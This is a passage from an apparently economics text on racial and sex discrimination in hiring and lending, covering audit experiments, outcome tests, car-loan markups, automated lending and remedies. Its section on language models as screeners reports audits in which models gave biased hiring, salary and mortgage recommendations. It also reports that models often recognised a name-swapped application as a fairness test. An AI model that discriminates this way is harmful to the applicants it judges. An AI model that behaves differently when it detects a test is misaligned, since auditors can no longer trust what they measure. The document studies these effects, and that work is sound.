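Many US states and cities have barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, a policy known as "ban the box". Supporters expected the policy to help Black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested its effect by sending about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans took effect (*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, 2018). They varied the applicant's name and whether he had a felony conviction.

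Employers that asked about criminal records called applicants without a conviction 63% more often than those with one. Before a ban on the question, these employers called white applicants 7% more often than similar black applicants. After they removed the question, the difference grew to 43%. Employers apparently used race to guess who had a conviction when they could no longer ask.

The size of the change suggests that employers guessed badly. Suppose that callback rates rise linearly with the chance that an applicant has no conviction, and that the original 7% advantage for white applicants stays the same. To produce a 43% difference, employers would have to assume that about 65% of black applicants had a conviction, even if they assumed that no white applicants did. Sarah Shannon and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about a third of black men in the United States had a felony conviction.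 Agan and Starr also concluded that employers were exaggerating the real difference in conviction rates.

A profit-optimized model that loses an informative input also shifts weight to inputs that correlate with it, as the model that lost postcodes shifted weight to shops. If the model is trained on outcome data, it will estimate the correlation from those data instead of from a stereotype, so the shift should be smaller than the one Agan and Starr found. The model would still penalize black applicants who have no criminal record.

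### What a callback gap leaves open

A name can tell an employer about an applicant's social class as well as her race. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether class affected callbacks, using the share of babies with each name whose mothers had finished high school. Among the black women's names, this ranged from 31% for Latonya to 77% for Aisha. If employers were reacting to class, the names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. The correlation was negative in all four combinations of race and sex, though none was statistically significant. Each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The same objection applies to newer audits such as *AgentFairBench* (2026), an audit of software, which acknowledges that the racial signal varies between names and is mixed up with socioeconomic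 status.

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a less obvious objection in the early 1990s. Identical résumés show employers the same qualifications, but employers also guess about qualities they cannot see, and they may think those qualities vary more in one group. Suppose an applicant's chance of a callback equals her chance of meeting the employer's standard, and her résumé puts her 15 points below it. Employers expect unseen qualities to average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 points in group A and 12 in group B. Then 6.7% of group A and 10.6% of group B get a callback. If the résumé instead puts her 15 points above the standard, the figures are 93.3% and 89.4%. The experiment would seem to show bias towards group B in the first case and against it in the second, although employers think the groups are equally good on average.

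In 2012, David Neumark proposed a correction for differences in how much applicants' unseen qualities vary, for use in experiments that also vary résumé quality. The more the unseen qualities vary, the less a better résumé raises an applicant's chance of a callback. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, stronger predicted résumé quality raised the callback rate from 7.2% to 13.6% for white names, but only from 5.4% to 8.6% for black names. If unseen qualities are normally distributed, these rates imply that employers thought black applicants' unseen qualities were about one and a half times as variable as white applicants'. Because callbacks were rare, the extra variability would have helped black applicants. Without that difference, the gap in this part of the data would have been about 9 percentage points instead of 3.4.

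The correction assumes that employers value a stronger résumé equally, whoever sends it. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that the response may instead be weak because busy employers stop reading when they see a black name. In that case the 9-point figure is misleading, though the original gap still stands.

Even a perfectly measured gap does not show its cause, because the mistaken and prejudiced employers in the earlier example would call back the same applicants. *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination* notes that correspondence tests have been better at showing that discrimination exists than at explaining it.

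Better credentials helped black applicants less than white ones. If employers had assumed that black applicants were weaker in skills the résumé did not show, better credentials should have helped black applicants more. Credentials would help them less if employers found their credentials less informative, as in Aigner and Cain's theory, but Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that many of the credentials, such as a software certificate, are easy to check. The evidence on whether customers' prejudice contributes to the gap is mixed. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no larger gap in jobs with more customer contact, whereas Kline and colleagues found larger gaps in industries whose jobs require more social interaction.

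### Language models as the screeners

Kline and colleagues found that the gaps were similar across the outside suppliers that run companies' hiring websites, so screening software probably did not cause the differences between companies. Since then, employers and lenders have begun to use large language models, programs that learn from text and answer questions in words. Researchers can easily audit one by giving it the same application under both names and counting how often its answer changes.

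Developers train these models to predict text and then adjust them to give answers that people approve of, so they do not fit the definition of a profit-optimized model. Unless a firm retrains the model on the firm's own results, the model has never learned which applicants repay a loan or do a job well, so its treatment of different groups need not be profitable.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, based their audit on Kline and colleagues' experiment. They asked 14 models to act as hiring managers and answer yes or no to each candidate in 24,024 pairs for real US entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the black-named one in 443. This 2.1-point gap is the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers. The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, showed either no significant gap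 or one that favoured black names, the largest being 3.0 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues think developers' adjustments after initial training caused the reversal, but they did not test this. The older end of the trend is also based on only one model.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they allowed for the number of tests. When they planted artificial bias in some of the data, the audit reliably detected large disparities but not ones as small as those that researchers disagree about.

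Salary estimates showed a different pattern. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,484 résumés to five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, in male and female versions for each of six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether it was told to act as a regular recruiter or a senior expert. Differences by race were less consistent. The versions also described men and women differently, for example calling a woman "understanding" and a man "technical". When the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap in estimates, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

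The gaps were much larger in lending. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took real US mortgage applications, added a race and a credit score, and asked eight models for a recommendation. On average, a black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's for the same chance of approval. The models also recommended higher interest rates for black applicants. The difference was 35 basis points in the main experiment, more than four times the gap that Bartlett and colleagues measured on actual home-purchase loans. Disparities remained when the researchers signalled race through names or cities instead of stating it.

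Black and white borrowers in the actual loan records had similar delinquency rates, so Bowen and colleagues conclude that the recommendations do not appear to maximize profit. A lender that followed them would overcharge or reject creditworthy applicants. Competition can correct this as long as rivals are not using the same model.

### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the question researchers ask. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine models compare résumés from applicants with different ethnic backgrounds. When the models had to choose one of two, the selection ratio was 0.39, far below US regulators' four-fifths threshold. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. The apparent bias arose mostly because the models tended to pick the first résumé they saw and to prefer résumés with more content. Vohra and Ravikiran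 also found that being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any race or sex difference they measured.

The choice of measure can also magnify a small difference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of jobs for which each group got the highest score. If one group always scores 92 out of 100 and another always scores 93, the averages are almost equal, but the first group never comes top. An employer who interviews only the highest scorers would exclude the first group, while one who interviews everyone above 80 would interview both.

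Results also depend on how researchers signal the group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that the cue could change the size and even the direction of the measured bias.

Models may also recognize the test, whereas employers in the old audits with actors did not know its purpose. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four copies of the same application under different names and later asked what the request had been for, it called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, unprompted. The models always ranked such copies as equal, but they also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may simply reflect identical content.

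Instructions to be fair also have mixed effects. Adding the words "use no bias" to the request closed the approval gap in Bowen and colleagues' experiment and cut the interest-rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. But Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks in which such instructions stopped working once the request included realistic details about the job. The remaining bias favoured black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

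### How a model can pass the audit and still use proxies

Changing only the name on an application tests whether a model responds to names, and many lenders' models pass automatically because they never receive one. In the earlier example, lenders saw each borrower's postcode and clothes shop but not her group, and both inputs were linked to default only through the group. The table shows what different audits of that model would find, starting from a borrower who lives in the north and uses the shop that group A prefers.

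| What differs between the two versions | Rate, group A version | Rate, group B version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0 |
| Name and postcode | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 |
| Name, postcode and shop | 8.8% | 14.1% | 5.3 |
| Nothing held fixed (actual group averages) | 9.8% | 13.0% | 3.2 |

The first audit correctly shows that the model does not use names, but it holds address and shop fixed, and those two inputs produce the gap between the groups. The third audit overstates the average gap because only 64% of each group has both the typical address and the typical shop.

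Language models can infer a person's background from much less obvious information. Tan and colleagues removed names from résumés written for Singapore jobs and added only languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and sex mainly from the activities and hobbies. The 18 models tended to give the highest ratings to résumés with details typical of Chinese and white men, and the lowest to those with details typical of Malay and Indian women.

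Removing languages from résumés would not be enough to hide applicants' backgrounds. Chen and Xiao gave every résumé the same language and varied only the description of community work and interests, and the models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time. But this rarely affected their scoring, and minority applicants' scores differed from those of otherwise identical Anglo applicants by less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model that can infer an applicant's group therefore will not necessarily treat that group differently, though Chen and Xiao caution that their test could not separate faint effects from noise.

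Even ordinary wording can be a proxy for sex. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that researchers anonymized German résumés written by language models and replaced gendered words, but could still predict sex from them. The neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist) consistently indicated a woman's résumé. A model that learns from past decisions can learn to penalize such signs. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts how an internal Amazon recruiting tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", a rule that swapping first names would not have exposed.

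In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a neighbourhood's minority share as a proxy for the applicant's race. They took 8,373 mortgage applications that US lenders had refused and showed each one twice to each of four small, freely available models. The applicant's finances stayed the same and only the neighbourhood changed, from one with many minority residents to a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The models saw the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share, but not the applicant's race or name.

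Three of the four models refused the version from the minority neighbourhood significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 55% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34% of the matched versions. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gap, and sometimes widened it. The fourth model, from Mistral, refused both versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it tended to list more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood.

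Llama-3.1-8B is also the model that favoured black names most strongly in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit. The two audits show that the model's result in a name-swapping test is a poor guide to how it treats people from minority neighbourhoods. They concern different tasks, so they do not show that it would favour black names in lending too.

A lender could delete the minority share from the application, but the postcode would still carry some of the same information. Auditors could change the postcode too, as in the second row of the table, but an address, unlike a name, may predict default partly for reasons unrelated to race, such as local job losses. Because a fictitious borrower never repays or defaults, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference in price reflects real risk.

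## What loan records show

Lenders learn whether their borrowers repay, which experiments with fictitious applicants cannot reveal. Researchers often use loan records to compare the interest rates that people with similar files pay, but the lender may have known something that the files omit. Becker suggested avoiding this problem by comparing how much the lender earned on each group.

### Becker's outcome test

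Suppose a lender charges everyone 14.44% and pays 3% for funds, so he breaks even on a borrower with a 10% chance of default. Without prejudice, he approves applicants from both groups up to that limit, and his riskiest loans to each group earn no profit. If he dislikes group B, he might approve its members only up to a 6% chance of default, so his riskiest loans to them earn $4.58 per $100 lent. The outcome test compares the marginal loans, those he only just approved, in each group. If one group's marginal loans earn more, he held that group to a stricter standard.

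Records rarely show which loans were marginal, so researchers often compare average default rates across all the loans made to each group. This can give the wrong answer, a problem called inframarginality. Suppose 100 people from each group apply. In group A, 60 have a 2% chance of default, 20 have a 6% chance and 20 have a 10% chance. In group B, 10 have a 2% chance, 50 have a 6% chance and 40 have a 10% chance.

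| Lender | Highest risk he accepts, group A | Highest risk he accepts, group B | Average default rate, group A | Average default rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard for both | 10% | 10% | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| Stricter with group B | 10% | 6% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

The second lender turned away 40 members of group B whom he would have accepted from group A. But group B's borrowers default more often than group A's in both rows, so a researcher who looked only at average default rates would conclude that both lenders had been lenient with group B.

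Comparing profits instead of default rates reduces the problem if the lender sets each rate according to risk. If he charges the three kinds of borrower the rates at which he expects to break even (5.10%, 9.57% and 14.44%), his average profit is zero on both groups, however many risky borrowers each contains. If he adds two percentage points to every rate he charges group B, his average profit on that group rises to $1.86 per $100.

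A lender can discriminate and still pass a test that compares profits across groups. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender who refuses some minority applicants at random and offers the rest fair terms. A lender who charges everyone in group B the same high rate because the group defaults more on average also passes, since the rate only covers his losses. If a lender earns more on group B, the cause could be dislike of the group, an overestimate of its risk, or a markup for people who do not shop around.

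### Car loans

US car lenders do not record applicants' race. *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market* (Butler, Mayer and Weston, 2021) therefore matches a 1% sample of US credit records with mortgage records, which do include it. The matched sample has about 79,000 people a year from 2005 to 2017, all of whom took out a mortgage on their own at some point between 2010 and 2016. The paper counts a search for a car loan as successful if the person took one out that year. A refusal by one lender does not count if another lender made the loan, so the measure comes close to testing whether the market as a whole serves people whom some firms reject, which is the question Becker's theory raises.

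Black and Hispanic applicants got loans 1.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with similar credit scores, debts and incomes. Lowering an applicant's credit score by 26 points would have had about the same effect. An estimated 80,000 or more minority applicants a year failed to get loans they would have received if they were white. Without data on credit quality, the gap would have looked three times as large.

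Minority borrowers who got loans paid 70 basis points more than similar white borrowers, which cost them an average of about $410 in today's money. They defaulted slightly less often than white borrowers with similar files and loan terms, though the difference in the full sample could be due to chance. Among borrowers with low credit scores, who are closest to being refused, minority borrowers defaulted 2.3 percentage points less often, a statistically significant difference. If lenders had been responding to risks that the researchers could not see, minority borrowers should have defaulted more often. Inframarginality makes this result more convincing, because if minority borrowers' finances were weaker in ways the records miss, their average default rate should have been higher.

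Butler and colleagues also looked at the same people's credit card applications in the same year. Card companies, which mostly decide by algorithm, extended as much new credit to minority applicants as to white ones. If minority applicants' finances had a hidden weakness, card companies should have lent them less too, though a car loan and a credit card are different products.

Competition seems to have narrowed the approval gap, which was significantly wider in the third of counties where a few banks held most of the deposits. The interest-rate gap was also wider there, but the difference was not statistically significant. Deposits are an imperfect measure of competition in this market because finance companies, which lend through car dealers, make about 40% of the loans. Both gaps were widest in the states where people most often searched Google for racial slurs. In those states the approval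 gap was 2.8 points, compared with 0.9 elsewhere, and minority borrowers paid 125 basis points more than similar white borrowers.

Regulation had a larger measured effect on rates than competition did. In March 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, warned lenders that they were responsible for discriminatory rates set by car dealers on their behalf. That December it ordered Ally Financial, a large car lender, to pay $98 million. The unexplained rate gap fell from 84 basis points in 2011–2013 to 35 in 2014–2017, and almost all of the fall came in counties where finance companies did the most lending. Minority applicants' approval rates did not fall. If the extra interest had compensated lenders for extra risk, they should have refused more of these applicants after giving it up.

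The findings are consistent with either dislike or mistaken beliefs, and Butler and colleagues call both "discrimination." A later version of the paper, *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, reports the same main figures but calls the rate gaps "unexplained racial differences" instead of discrimination. The sample includes only people who got mortgages, so it leaves out many of the borrowers with the weakest credit, among whom the approval gap was wider.

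### The dealer's markup

About 80% of US car loans go through a dealer. The lender looks at the application and quotes the dealer a minimum rate, which the customer does not see. The dealer can add a markup, usually up to 2 percentage points, and keeps most of the extra interest. Many lenders discourage dealers from telling customers that the markup exists.

The Chicago Fed's *Evidence of Racial Discrimination in the $1.4 Trillion Auto Loan Market* (2023) summarizes Jonathan Lanning's study of millions of these loans, mostly made between 2008 and 2013. Lanning estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. Differences in markups accounted for almost all of the racial gap in interest rates. The most common markup was zero for white borrowers and the full 2 points for Black borrowers, which added almost $1,400 to the cost of a typical loan of $25,000 over five years. The average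 gap was only 0.21 points, or about $145 on the same loan, because many people in both groups paid no markup or the maximum.

Lanning tested three explanations for the gap:

- **Statistical discrimination.** If dealers used race to fill in what they did not know, they should have given less weight to a Black customer's good credit score. He found no sign of this.
- **Search.** If unprejudiced dealers charged Black customers more because other dealers would treat them badly, markups should have been higher where Black customers had worse alternatives. They were not.
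- **Dislike.** Markups followed the prejudice of the marginal discriminator in each state, which Lanning measured much as Charles and Guryan had done for wages, and did not follow average prejudice. Where marginal prejudice was one standard deviation higher, a Black borrower would pay over $1,500 more interest on an average new car loan.

Black customers also paid virtually the same price as white customers for the same model of car, so weaker bargaining does not seem to explain the markups. The result for marginal prejudice is harder to interpret, because Black customers in Becker's model escape the most prejudiced dealers by going elsewhere, but a customer who does not know that a markup exists cannot choose a dealer for its low markup. She would have to judge dealers by something else, such as how rudely they treat her. The state comparison also has the same weakness as the wage version,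 because prejudiced states may differ in other ways.

Competition has difficulty removing a markup that customers cannot see. A dealer who charged Black customers no markup would earn less on each of their loans and attract few more of them, because they could not see the savings. Prejudice also costs the dealer nothing, whereas Becker's employer loses money by acting on his. If software replaced the dealer's finance staff and chose the most profitable markup, it would do so without any racial prejudice, but it would learn that customers who are unaware of the markup accept the maximum. The racial gap would then depend on whether the software could identify those customers.

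### Staff with short-term targets

A lender's staff can turn away profitable borrowers without disliking them or misjudging their risk. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) studied a British firm that makes small loans at annual rates of about 600%. First loans averaged just under £300. The paper covers 45,507 first-time applications that 254 employees handled between 2012 and 2014. The firm set the size and price of each loan, and the employee could only accept or refuse.

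The firm assigned applicants to employees in rotation, which let the researchers identify marginal loans, those that one employee would approve and another would refuse. Suppose two employees each see 100 similar applicants, and the lenient one lends to 70 while the strict one lends to 60. If the lenient employee's loans earn £18,000 in total and the strict one's earn £16,000, the ten extra loans earned an average of £200 each. The method assumes that the lenient employee would accept everyone the strict one accepts.

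Marginal loans to applicants born in Britain earned £195 each, and those to immigrants earned £568 more. Marginal loans to older applicants earned £348 more than those to younger ones, while those to men and women earned the same. The firm was therefore refusing immigrants and older people who would have been more profitable than some of the British-born and younger applicants it accepted. Comparing average loans would have missed most of these differences because of inframarginality, showing gaps of only £102 for immigrants and £88 for older people.

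Dobbie and colleagues attribute the refusals to how the firm paid its staff. Employees earned bonuses for making loans and lost money if borrowers defaulted within the first few months. The firm made most of its profit later, when customers topped up their loans or took out new ones. Among borrowers who were equally profitable in the long run, immigrants and older people were more likely to default early, possibly because they had less cash to cover an unexpected bill. The bonus scheme therefore gave employees a reason to refuse them. The firm could not easily reward long-term results, because 62% of the staff left within six months.

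Three findings support this explanation over dislike or stereotypes. The same test found no significant gaps when it used early default in place of profit. The employees' choices were nearly as good as a machine-learning model's at avoiding early default, but worse than chance at raising long-run profit. And the firm usually assigned immigrants to staff of the same nationality. The evidence is weaker for older applicants. Marginal older borrowers were 14 percentage points less likely to default early than younger ones, and although this difference was not statistically significant, older applicants may have faced a stricter standard on early default as well.

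Any lender whose staff leave quickly faces the same problem, so a rival would not necessarily have done better. Software could solve the problem. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that the firm would have earned about 30% more per applicant if a model trained on long-run profit had made the decisions, and they found no bias by nationality, age or sex in the model's predictions. Leaving those three characteristics out of the model would have cost the firm little. The estimate assumes that refused applicants would have behaved like similar people who got loans, which the researchers could not check because of selective labels. They also could not tell whether the applicants would have been better off with a loan at 600%.

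A model can reproduce the employees' mistake if its owner trains it on the same short-term result. Suppose an early default costs the lender £200. One applicant has a 20% chance of early default and will otherwise bring in £150 over two years, while another has a 35% chance and will otherwise bring in £400. The first is worth £80 on average and the second £190. A model that refuses anyone with more than a 30% chance of early default accepts the first applicant and refuses the second. Its predictions could be perfectly calibrated, so comparing predicted with actual early defaults would not reveal the mistake.

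Lenders are tempted to train models on early defaults because the results arrive within months, whereas a two-year profit figure describes customers from two years ago. But a lender can keep a model for longer than six months and retrain it once the long-run records exist. A competitor that did this first could profitably lend to people whom the others refuse.

### An automated lender

In a paper also titled *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots and colleagues applied a version of the outcome test to the US online lending platform whose pricing method was described earlier. They calculated the annual return on 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 and estimated borrowers' race and sex from their names and addresses.

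| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The platform charged Black borrowers too little for their risk, since it earned less on them than on others, and it charged women too much. By Becker's test, the software favoured Black borrowers over other groups and men over women.

The platform set higher targets for riskier loans, which complicates the comparison because riskier groups should then be more profitable even if it treats everyone alike. Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups and had higher targets, so they should have been slightly more profitable than other borrowers, but they were less profitable.

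The platform did not give the researchers its risk scores, so they built a similar model from the same inputs, without race or sex. The model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but it underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's own prices followed the same pattern. Among people who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more than white borrowers and women defaulted less than men.

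Coots and colleagues also considered whether Black borrowers and men might be better at shopping around and so accept only favourable offers. They estimated what the platform would have earned if every borrower had accepted their first offer, and the differences between groups remained.

A model that cannot use race makes this kind of error when groups differ in ways that its inputs do not capture. For example, some borrowers may have relatives who can lend them money in an emergency, which credit files do not record. Suppose that one in ten people with identical files is Black, and that the chance of default is 14% for the Black borrowers and 10% for the others. A model without race predicts a 10.4% chance of default for everyone, so the lender charges everyone 14.96% interest to break even. The lender then loses $4.14 per $100 lent to the Black borrowers and earns $0.46 per $100 lent to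 the others.

Adding race and sex to the model, which US law forbids lenders from doing, corrected its errors. It would also have raised the average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men, and lowered approval rates by 3 points for Black borrowers and half a point for men. But it hardly improved the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk. The chance that the model would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter rose only from 66.5% to 66.7%. A lender that judged its model by this common measure would not notice the errors, even though its returns differed by almost a percentage point between men and women.

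The audit covers one lender's borrowers, not the people it refused. Errors in guessing borrowers' race could also make the measured gaps smaller than the true ones. But Coots and colleagues cite research that found errors in the same direction in credit scores, which underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women with poor credit.

### Mortgage refusals

Most US mortgage lenders run applications through automated systems from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA. These systems recommend whether to accept an application, without using race or neighbourhood. A human underwriter then makes the final decision and can overrule the recommendation.

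*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. The table shows how the gap changed as the researchers compared increasingly similar applicants.

| What the comparison holds equal | Black–white gap in refusals | Hispanic–white gap in refusals |
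|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 points | 3.1 points |
| The automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Also credit score, debts, income, size of the loan relative to the house, place and lender | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

A comparable study of lending in the early 1990s found unexplained gaps of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Even the remaining gap of 1 to 2 points may partly reflect differences in risk. Black applicants were 1.5 points more likely to get a negative recommendation than white applicants whose recorded finances looked the same. The systems that made these recommendations do not use race, so they must have been responding to something missing from the data, such as applicants' savings.

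Some lenders also set stricter standards than the automated systems. Bhutta and colleagues measured how often each of the 100 largest lenders refused white applicants with similar files. Unexplained racial gaps were largest at the strictest lenders and close to zero at the least strict. The strictest lenders' loans also tended to perform better than the borrowers' files would predict, as would be expected if those lenders were screening for risks that the data omit. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that the gaps were wider where lenders had more market power or where racial hostility was stronger, or that they were smaller at online lenders.

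The 2025 journal version gives the same range of 1 to 2 points. It casts doubt on the much larger gap in refusals that Bartlett and colleagues reported without individual credit scores. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of that earlier work by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reported that loan officers wrongly rejected 740,000 to 1.3 million minority applicants from 2009 to 2015. The studies cover different periods, so some of the decline could be real.

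Researchers still disagree about how much the remaining gaps matter. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) used almost every US mortgage application and found that differences in approval and pricing shrank once they allowed for creditworthiness but "remain economically meaningful". The overall gap can still matter when the gap between similar applicants is small. If lenders had followed the automated recommendations exactly, the refusal rate would still have been about 9 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants. Most of the disparity comes from differences in credit scores, debts and savings, which may result from earlier discrimination.

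### When banks automated

The clearest comparison of people and software comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which the US government created in 2020 to support small businesses through the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders made the loans and the government guaranteed them in full, so lenders had no reason to worry about default. A fixed formula set the size of each loan. Lenders received far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve first.

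*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) estimated the owner's race for 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans from fintech lenders, which had automated the most, but only 6.2% of those from the four largest banks and 3.3% of those from small banks. These lenders differ in other ways, so the researchers also studied small banks that switched to automated processing during the programme. The share of these banks' loans going to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks that did not switch.

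Part of the increase came because cheaper processing made small loans worthwhile and lenders could reach businesses far from a branch. Black-owned businesses tended to be smaller and in places with fewer bank branches. When Howell and colleagues compared loans of similar size to similar firms in similar places, the increase was still 4.3 points. The increase was larger in areas with more racial hostility, which suggests that automation also removed opportunities for staff to act on prejudice.

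Lendio, an online marketplace, sent about 280,000 loan applications to banks and fintech lenders more or less at random. Fintech lenders approved Black-owned firms as often as others, but Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan from the bank that received their application. They were also 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from any lender, so other lenders did not make up for the banks' refusals.

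The government paid banks a fixed share of each loan, so a bank with more applications than it could process lost almost nothing by putting a Black-owned business at the back of the queue. It earned just as much from another customer's loan of the same size. Employers with many applicants for each job are in the same position. The software in this study also had a simpler task than a profit-optimized model has, because it checked documents such as payroll records and did not predict default. The study therefore cannot show whether more accurate prediction would widen racial gaps, as Fuster and colleagues found in mortgages.

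### Which causes fit which lenders

The strongest evidence that human decision-makers discriminate out of dislike comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, where no belief about default, right or wrong, gave a bank a reason to refuse a loan. The dealer markups also fit dislike, though dealers may have charged more to customers who seemed unlikely to question the rate. In both cases, people had discretion and lost little or no money by using it unfairly. The British staff also had discretion, but their bonuses explain their choices better than prejudice. US mortgage underwriters have less discretion, since they start from an automated recommendation and are closely regulated, and the unexplained gap in their refusals is small.

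The records from automated lenders can all be explained without assuming that lenders dislike any group of borrowers. Differences in borrowers' finances account for most of the gap in automated mortgage recommendations. The online platform's errors came from a model that did not use race or sex, and they lowered Black borrowers' rates while raising women's. Bartlett and colleagues found that fintech mortgage lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more. This is compatible with the platform's results because those mortgage lenders bore almost no default risk, so markups are the more likely source of their gap.

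Most of these comparisons involve different products as well as different decision-makers. Only the banks that automated show what happened when a lender replaced people with software, and their software had no default risk to price.

Competition would affect these gaps in different ways. A rival could win over a Black car buyer by offering her a loan without the markup, if she found out about it. On the online platform, a rival that predicted risk more accurately would compete for women, whom the platform overcharges, and leave the platform with the Black borrowers on whom it earns less. If lenders found a lawful input that captured the missing information about risk, competition would push Black borrowers' rates up. The platform would then earn more equal returns across groups and come closer to passing the outcome test.

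## What this implies for rules on profit-optimized decisions

Competition can help one group and hurt another in the same market, so a regulator has to know what causes a gap before choosing a remedy.

### Choosing a remedy

| Cause of the gap | Remedy | Can one firm act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice, in staff or in the past decisions a model copies | Easier entry for new firms, and oversight of staff and training data | Yes, often at a profit |
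| Prediction errors | Better data and deliberate test lending | Yes, but rivals may copy what it learns |
| Markups on people who do not shop around | Price comparison | Yes, but it gives up profit |
| Accurate proxies | A rule that binds every firm | No, because rivals take its safest customers |

Competition from new firms helps reduce discrimination when prejudice costs existing firms money. It helps less when prejudice costs them nothing, as with banks that had too many relief applications and car dealers whose customers could not see the markup. In those cases, regulators have to supervise the people who have discretion. Supervising a model starts with the outcome it was trained to predict. If a lender trained its model on loan officers' approvals, an examiner can require it to retrain the model on repayments, but there will be no repayment data for applicants the officers refused.

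A lender can collect the missing repayment data through trial loans like the 400 in the earlier example, as long as it chooses the borrowers by lottery from the people its model turns down. If staff picked the borrowers, they would choose the ones who looked safest, and the lender would learn little about the rest.

Price comparison limits markups only for borrowers who compare, but a cap on the markup would protect the others too. In the earlier example, where applicants from a comparison website paid a markup of 1 point and recommended applicants paid 5, a 2-point cap would cut the gap between the groups' average rates from 1.2 points to 0.3. Unlike a cap on the interest rate, a markup cap would not push lenders to refuse risky borrowers, because lenders could still charge for the risk. But the regulator would need to know each borrower's break-even rate, which lenders have a reason to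 overstate.

If only one lender gives up an accurate proxy, it loses its safest customers, so only a rule for all lenders will hold. The European Union has had such a rule for insurance since December 2012, requiring insurers to offer men and women the same premiums. A rule like this stops rivals from winning overcharged customers with lower prices, but those customers can still leave the market. In the example where every borrower pays 11.35%, suppose a quarter of group A decides not to borrow at that rate. The default rate among the remaining borrowers rises from 7.5% to 7.9%, and the break-even rate rises to 11.78%. The regulator also has to examine the market as a whole, because lenders that each pass a fairness test can together leave more of one group's good borrowers than the other's without an offer.

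### Whether accurate proxies are unfair

One objection to an accurate proxy is that it judges a person by her group's average, so a reliable borrower in group B pays for other people's defaults. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all prediction generalizes. A credit score also groups together people who differ, and a lender that refused to generalize could not lend at all. Anyone making this objection therefore needs a reason why generalizing by race is worse than generalizing by credit score. One reason is that a person can improve her credit score by paying her bills on time, but she cannot change her race. Another is that lenders, employers and insurers may all rate the same group as risky, so its members are disadvantaged repeatedly by the same average.

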